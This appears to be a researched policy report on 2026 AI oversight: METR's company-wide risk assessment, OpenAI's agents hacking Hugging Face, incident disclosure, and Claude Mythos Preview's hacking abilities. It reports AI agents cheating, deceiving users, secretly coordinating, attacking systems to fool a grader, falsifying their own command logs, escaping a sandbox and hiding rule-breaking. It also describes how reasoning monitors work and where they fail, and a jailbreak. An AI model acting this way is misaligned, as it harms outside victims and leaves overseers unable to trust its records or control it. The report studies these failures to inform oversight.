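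The evidence on motive came mostly from cheating. Agents routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions to finish, or appear to finish, hard tasks. On a sufficiently hard version of one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* noted that the report documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. 80,000 Hours's summary of METR's conclusion omitted the word "plausibly" and described agents pursuing "their own independent goals", so a legislator who read only the summary would think the evidence stronger than it was.

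On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models still had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so a company that monitored this text would probably catch serious misbehaviour. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many real cases but varied in quality.

Some of this was new to the public. Companies had reported cheating in their system cards, but at much lower rates, a difference 80,000 Hours attributes to the difficulty of METR's tasks. METR learned of some of the incidents from the companies' private reports. It also used information about the models' architecture to establish that no company's most capable model could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. This finding did not rule out the "instinctual" reasoning that METR and Anthropic had disagreed about in 2025.

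METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training might produce tidy text that no longer reflects what the model is doing. METR could test how well the models performed without written reasoning, but it could not inspect every training run. It had tested a monitoring system from the inside only at Anthropic, where a METR researcher spent three weeks in a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee had suggested. In October 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed the gaps affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

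METR was also looking only for rogue agents, so it had no particular reason to ask about contractors. The gap in Anthropic's safeguards on its contractors' platforms was open throughout the four weeks of the exercise.

### Why METR assesses a whole company, repeatedly

Developers usually publish their test results when they release a model. METR thinks assessing the company at regular intervals is a much more promising way to evaluate risks from misalignment. An agent's opportunity to do harm depends on the company's security and monitoring, which tests of the model alone cannot measure. The risk can also grow without a new model, for instance if staff give their agents wider permissions.

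A launch may also come too late for an assessment, or never happen. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026 and had not released any of them when METR described them in November. An assessor who waited for a launch could not have tested them by then, although they were already contributing to Anthropic's research.

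Periodic assessments go out of date. METR published its report two months after its four-week assessment window closed, and it expected the risk to rise within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Regulators who relied on such reports would also need companies to tell them about sudden changes between assessments.

### Measuring how much AI speeds up research

If AI is speeding up AI research, governments have less time to prepare for each new capability. Companies have often measured any speedup by asking small numbers of staff, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6. Separately from the risk report, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The respondents, who were not a sample of the four companies' staff, included 129 academics and doctoral students (the largest group), 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers.

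METR asked separately about speed and value because people may use AI to quickly do things that are hardly worth doing. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI does not affect, and the other four using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 156 hours, so the researcher has worked 3.9 times as fast. But if the project barely needed a website, AI has only slightly increased the value of the week's work.

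The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, a team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

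These figures are rough. METR found participants through GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and through academic directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. It paid about 70 per cent of participants, $200 each on average. METR discarded 10 of the 359 responses because they contained inconsistent or impossible answers, but the remaining answers could still be wrong. In METR's early 2025 experiment, people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points.

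METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. The survey is weak evidence about how fast research was moving at Anthropic or OpenAI, and is more useful as a draft of the questions those companies should ask. METR advised them to define value carefully and to give priority to managers and productivity researchers over the individuals doing the work.

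METR obtained far better evidence at Anthropic later in the year. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it analysed the company's internal data and interviewed employees. Users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reported. The models' benchmark scores were rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating the estimate of personal productivity as a measure of the company's overall progress would therefore overstate the acceleration about sixfold.

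METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its team did not agree on everything, and it warned that the result might hold only for well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR had read the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

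This disagreement matters because Anthropic's August finding that no model had crossed its threshold for automated research exempted it from a compulsory external review. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the Frontier Risk Report, as thinking after she read METR's November findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He said that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

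Outsiders could not settle the question, because Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, and it applies most strongly to the evidence a government would most want to see.

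### How independent METR is

METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, according to METR's account of its funding. Its supporters include the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. In September 2026, it had recently secured commitments of about $71 million, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. It had only around 35 employees and was finding it harder to recruit researchers than to raise money.

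METR does depend on the companies in other ways. They give it a significant number of free tokens, the units in which developers measure use of their models, and METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. They also give it access to unreleased models, which it cannot buy elsewhere. A company that disliked one report could refuse to take part in the next.

METR acknowledges that this affected the pilot. It let any company withdraw silently until the company had approved non-public information for the report, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and left. It was slow to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions. These compromises probably did little damage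 to a finding about all four companies together, but they make the report much less useful to a regulator who wants to know which company has the weakest safeguards.

Confidentiality also limits what METR's staff can say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with codenames for unreleased models and access only for the researchers who work on them. Staff may not use non-public information to comment on a developer, and outside official statements they should avoid claims such as "no company is close to a certain capability". Companies would be unlikely to share their secrets without such rules. But the rules also prevent the staff who know most about a model from correcting misleading public claims about it, and keep most of their colleagues from checking their interpretation of the evidence.

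Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the quality of the assessment. Otherwise a company could hire a friendly evaluator without outsiders noticing. She also thinks that companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify, and that investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence.

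The terms still vary between projects. For the test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two groups could not disclose the redacted material on their own. Anthropic agreed to more open terms in October, when it gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, and METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the hidden text, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

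Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company does. The arrangement does not close it completely, because evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. In the spring, METR had relied on information about architecture when it concluded that the models could not do long chains of reasoning in secret.

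## OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident and the reports that followed

METR's spring assessment considered what AI agents might do without permission inside a company. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing accessed external computer systems without authorisation, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and two outside research groups all published accounts, so readers can compare what OpenAI first told the public with what its staff had already seen.

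### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that the company had detected earlier that week and attributed to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had informed law enforcement but did not know which model the agents used. In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) quotes Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, who wrote that the company had suspected a frontier developer because the agents were so sophisticated.

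Hugging Face also reported that its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff had to use an open-weight model on their own computers. A developer testing its own model could easily miss this problem.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a security alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems led its staff to investigate. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, a day after it made the connection and eight days after the agents' activity at Hugging Face ended.

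In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) named its public model GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It said it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. It credited Hugging Face with stopping the intrusion and said its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but a reader could take it to mean OpenAI had noticed the break-in while it was happening. The statement did not mention any earlier warnings.

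Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. Delangue asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for $100 million in computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

OpenAI added to its account on 28 and 29 July. It now described the more capable model as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. It disclosed that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it was working with CrowdStrike, a security company, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, while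 OpenAI's update consisted of seven bullet points, as Fortune pointed out.

OpenAI disclosed the warning signs in August, first in a staff talk at a security conference and then in a technical report. In late May, an internal team had seen agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. The responders repaired the service. The tests resumed on 7 July, and four days later the agents broke into Hugging Face.

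OpenAI conceded that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. Other employees had observed the message exchange weeks before the outage on 5 July, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. If a regulator had asked those leaders at the time whether agents were coordinating in secret, they might honestly have answered no. A developer can leave a hazard out of its self-assessment without anyone meaning to hide it, because the people who saw the behaviour never discussed it with the people who write the assessment.

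OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the event a "warning shot" and set out new rules. OpenAI is defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, who must respond and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under such a rule, the staff on 27 June would have had to pause the test if they had classed the alert as among the most severe, because they knew the activity was real.

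OpenAI also calculated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That system was not running on these tests in July, and during the investigation OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The result is therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI could catch a similar incident than that it would catch a new kind.

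### What the outside investigators confirmed and added

OpenAI reported that CrowdStrike, which it had retained to assist its lawyers, helped validate key findings. METR and Redwood investigated how the models behaved and published their own conclusions on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

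OpenAI set the scope of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators could look at events from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the events in May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and remedies. The report answered seven questions, none about what OpenAI's staff had known or why they had let the tests continue. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, which are the most damaging part of the story.

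Within their scope, the investigators confirmed that the internal research model was mainly responsible. It powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. They also found that around 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

The later reports changed the explanation of why the incident happened. In July, OpenAI had said that models "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to a test broke into Hugging Face to get the answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of making contact with one another. The agents believed that an automated scorer would also check whether they had obtained the answers legitimately, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI had not used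 such a check. Its August summary also acknowledged that many agents had continued after they had the answers.

A model that steals answers shows that the test environment needs better security, but one that tries to deceive its grader also casts doubt on the evidence the developer collects about it. This matters for regulation because any law that relies on a developer's logs assumes that the models have not altered them. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents made the record show a different command from the one they had run. These trials were small and easy to spot. The investigators found no sign that agents had erased evidence on a large scale, but could not rule it out.

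The investigation also became more thorough because the investigators objected to the data they had received. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It invited them back after they questioned, in their first private report, how it had compiled the data, and again after they pointed out in their second report that the data was incomplete. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and just over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main messaging channel.

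Three people could not read all of this, so they delegated much of the work to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been plainly malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, it had considered that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its conclusions, as it did after the same kind of compromise in its spring report.

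Some facts remain private. OpenAI let the investigators quote 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although their private report included more than 100, and it redacted some details of how it trained and used the research model. OpenAI's technical report described the model in general terms as trained for persistence and collaboration with other agents. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the technical report left out the instructions staff gave the agents. METR and Redwood partly filled this gap by reporting that the instructions told agents to use only one specified method and warned that they would fail otherwise. When OpenAI published its report, it was still reviewing how it had handled the early warnings.

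### Anthropic and Meta look through their own records

Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first statement, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). A week later, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It had searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened, four of them affecting the same organisation. The earliest was in April.

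OpenAI's disclosure very probably prompted Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) referred to OpenAI's announcement and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, also concluded that OpenAI's case had inspired Anthropic to check its logs. Anthropic had held the evidence for three months without a reason to look for it.

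Anthropic classed the incidents as operational failures, not misalignment. *The Courtesy Regime*, a Harmonious Discourse essay on these disclosures, says an outside partner had misconfigured the tests, so the models had internet access although their instructions described the environments as isolated. Anthropic stressed that the models had only tried to complete their tasks and had never set out to escape. Help Net Security reported that in one incident an internal research model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. But in another incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on fifteen real systems belonging to outsiders.

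There is less evidence about Meta. The same essay found no comparable disclosure by the company as of early August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that by the end of the month Meta had said its models had hacked real systems during testing. This timing is consistent with one company's disclosure prompting the next, but does not prove it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds the Chinese developer Moonshot to the companies that disclosed incidents, and notes that all three companies reported their incidents months after they happened.

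### Whether the public depends on volunteers

Harmonious Discourse argues that the public knows about these failures only because somebody chose to reveal them, and that no law required OpenAI or Anthropic to publish. If reporting is optional, a developer's silence could mean it has had no incidents or has hidden several. The companies that disclose incidents then look more dangerous than those that say nothing. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic had not managed to reach one of them by the time it published.

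A company may also choose to reveal incidents that make its models look impressive. In Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security specialist Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI had faced the same suspicion over GPT-2 in 2019. But this explanation does not fit the August report well, because disclosing that on-call staff decided not to act on an alert does little to impress readers.

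The Hugging Face case is a counterexample to the claim that the public depends on developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, published an account and called the police before OpenAI knew that its models were involved. It might also have identified the source without OpenAI's admission, since it told OpenAI on 20 July that its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI system. OpenAI's disclosure made the identification faster and more certain, and added the history of the earlier warnings, which no victim could have supplied.

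Outside researchers found another case that OpenAI had decided not to disclose. On 4 September, Reuters reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers. Sydney Von Arx, head of the safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd had discovered the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of rogue agents. The agents had used the site to trade answers to a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), the company confirmed it only after the Reuters report.

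OpenAI said the edits were not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. This has some merit, because the agents had not broken into anything to edit a public wiki. But the activity went back to mid-May, which was further evidence of how early the agents had begun to communicate outside their tests. Reuters reported that other investigators soon found at least ten more sites that OpenAI's agents had used. OpenAI did not directly say how many there were or why it had not mentioned them.

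Victims, researchers and outside testers can therefore reveal incidents too, but each sees only part of what happens. Researchers can find traces on public websites, and victims can report intrusions if their security is good enough to detect them. When the victim notices nothing, or when the agents damage only the developer's own systems, the evidence may exist only in the developer's records. A reporting rule would add the most information in those cases.

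### OpenAI's policy for reporting misalignment

In early September OpenAI had no formal policy for disclosing such incidents, as Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted to Axios in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that other developers had none either. After the wiki story, OpenAI promised to write a policy, and on 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six incidents.

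Under this policy, any employee can flag behaviour that departed from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Safety staff then examine what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to tell the public. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no fixed deadline, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Each report should cover what the model did, any harm, how staff discovered the behaviour and what the company will do about it.

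This improves on OpenAI's earlier disclosures, which the company itself called "ad hoc", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Staff had often waited until they could combine several incidents in one report or add them to a system card. One of the six new cases, in which a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source, had happened in October 2025. The policy also covers behaviour that OpenAI has not yet fixed and that causes no measurable damage. The wiki edits were of this kind, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explained that they fit none of the categories for incident reports in the European code of practice that OpenAI has signed.

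The policy has two large gaps. OpenAI's own staff decide which cases to publish, and the policy sets no deadline for some cases, including those in which OpenAI may have to notify outsiders or review its safety more broadly. An incident like the one at Hugging Face would probably have no deadline. The new reports also cannot be used to work out how often such behaviour occurs. OpenAI warned that they were neither a full list nor representative of the most severe cases, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. Legislators can learn from them what kinds of misbehaviour to ask about, but not whether the problem is growing. OpenAI is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

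### What lawmakers did with the disclosures

Two days after OpenAI's first statement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow down or shut off their most powerful models on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* pointed out that the draft was dated 13 July, three days before even Hugging Face had said anything. The sponsors had therefore already written the bill when the disclosure gave them an argument for it.

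The draft would also have done little to reveal such an incident. Developers would have to report a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage, and a model hiding its actions from monitoring. Agents at OpenAI had practised falsifying their own records, which is close to the last of these. But the duty to report applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a structured test. The sponsors could not have known this on 13 July, but the later reports show that a test can itself cause the harm.

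Satter reported that the break-in also prompted lawmakers and researchers to call for stricter oversight of autonomous systems. In late August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into the break-in, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents. The subpoena and the preservation requests could produce evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, which the company had not asked METR and Redwood to examine.

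## How a hazard found in Claude Mythos Preview reached governments

Three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic warned that AI models were becoming capable of such attacks. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to put it on general sale. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Eight weeks later, the White House issued an executive order on models with strong hacking abilities. Ten days after that, the Commerce Department restricted two newer Anthropic models, and the company withdrew them from all its customers until the end of June.

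### What Anthropic's tests found

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use a model widely, to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using it on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it.

By then the standard tests were nearly useless. Anthropic ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, ten times each, and the model solved them every time. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description, it succeeded on 83 per cent of 1,507 tasks, against 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

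The jump was much larger for exploits, which are working attacks built on a flaw. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, tested the models on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced an exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so the figure overstates the danger to Firefox users. But Mythos Preview still did much better than its predecessors when Anthropic removed those two flaws. In another test, Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from one to five in severity. Opus 4.6's best result was a single crash at level three, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten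 fully updated programs.

Staff then used the model to look for flaws that nobody knew about. It found thousands that they considered serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most concerned that Claude Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the components of an attack and then combine those components into a complete one. This reduces the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

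Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Another developer could therefore produce the same hazard without intending to, so a government cannot rely on companies to announce that they are building a hacking model.

Anthropic's safety framework, which does not cover cyberattacks, also did not require the company to hold the model back. The system card for Mythos Preview rated catastrophic risks as low. A regulator who checked only whether Anthropic was following its own rules would have found no reason to delay a release that the company considered too dangerous.

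### What it published and what it kept private

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to give defenders a head start. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Its classifiers monitored these organisations' requests for misuse but did not block suspicious ones, because defenders need to make many of the same requests as attackers.

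Anthropic gave the public the test scores, a long system card and a technical account of a few repaired flaws. It withheld details of the rest because more than 99 per cent of them were still unfixed. For some of these it published a hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly produce a different document with the same code. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the company had it in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the hash proves nothing about the document's contents. It is still better than an ordinary redaction, which readers may never be able to check.

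Anthropic also paid security contractors to assess 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level in 98 per cent. From this sample, Anthropic estimated that it had reports of more than a thousand further critical flaws.

Maintainers of the affected programs were to receive the details in confidence as staff and contractors worked through the findings. Anthropic also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, but it has disclosed little more than the subject of those talks. Government organisations and other outsiders tested the model before the announcement, and the system card summarises some of their results without naming the testers. The public therefore cannot tell how much the officials who later drafted rules relied on unpublished evidence. Other governments had to ask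 for help. In early May the European Union was in contact with Anthropic about testing the region's banks for flaws, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026).

### What outsiders could test for themselves

The British government had early access to the model, so it could check Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities itself. Its AI Security Institute had run hacking tests on AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier systems on the same tasks, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out.

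The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated corporate network that an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over fully, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

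This network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also reported that the model failed on a second network, which simulated industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the office computers before reaching the machinery. Because the institute published the number of attempts, the set-up and the absence of defenders, other specialists had enough information to debate the result.

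A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

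The institute's tests could not confirm that Anthropic had found thousands of unknown flaws. Organisations that owned the software could check this better. Mozilla had fixed 22 security bugs in one version of Firefox after scanning it with Opus 4.6. With Mythos, it identified 271 flaws in a later version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Researchers without an invitation could not test the model.

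### From drug-style approval to a voluntary order

Around the end of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes options including a formal government review of every new model before release. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but have no power to block them. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that future models should have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). This was the strictest version of the idea, because a drug company must satisfy the regulator before it can sell a drug.

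President Trump postponed an earlier draft of the order (Burg and Worcester, 2026) and signed a weaker one on 2 June. He changed course after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the National Security Agency to use classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the industry to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution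 of repairs, and the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. This combination of early access for chosen partners and help for defenders looks much like Project Glasswing with the government added.

It is less clear how much of this Mythos Preview caused. Bloomberg Government named the model as an example of what the White House wanted to vet. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had worked with officials on the order's approach over the previous ten weeks, so that work began about two weeks after the April announcement. But a source told Axios, for *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), that a security framework was in the works before Mythos appeared. That framework concerned Pentagon-led tests of the AI that federal, state and local governments use, and was much narrower than the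 plan to vet every new model. Most likely, officials were already worried about AI in government systems, and Mythos Preview turned their attention to the whole industry. However, the order mentions neither the model nor Anthropic, and no public document records its drafters' reasons.

The order also addressed only one of the hazards Anthropic had disclosed. The April system card described an early version of the model that broke out of a restricted computer, as a tester had asked, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In rare cases, early versions had also broken rules and tried to hide it. The order deals with criminals who use AI and with flaws that need fixing, but does not cover models that go beyond their instructions. Within six weeks of the signing, OpenAI's agents were going beyond their instructions at Hugging Face.

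### The suspension in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. The administration had disclaimed compulsory licensing in a recent order, but it imposed this requirement under a different legal power.

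The government issued the directive after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific reason, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the letter. Most of what the public knows about the decision therefore comes from Anthropic.

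Anthropic objected that the report showed nothing dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. After reading it, she said that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents.

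The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also refused more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

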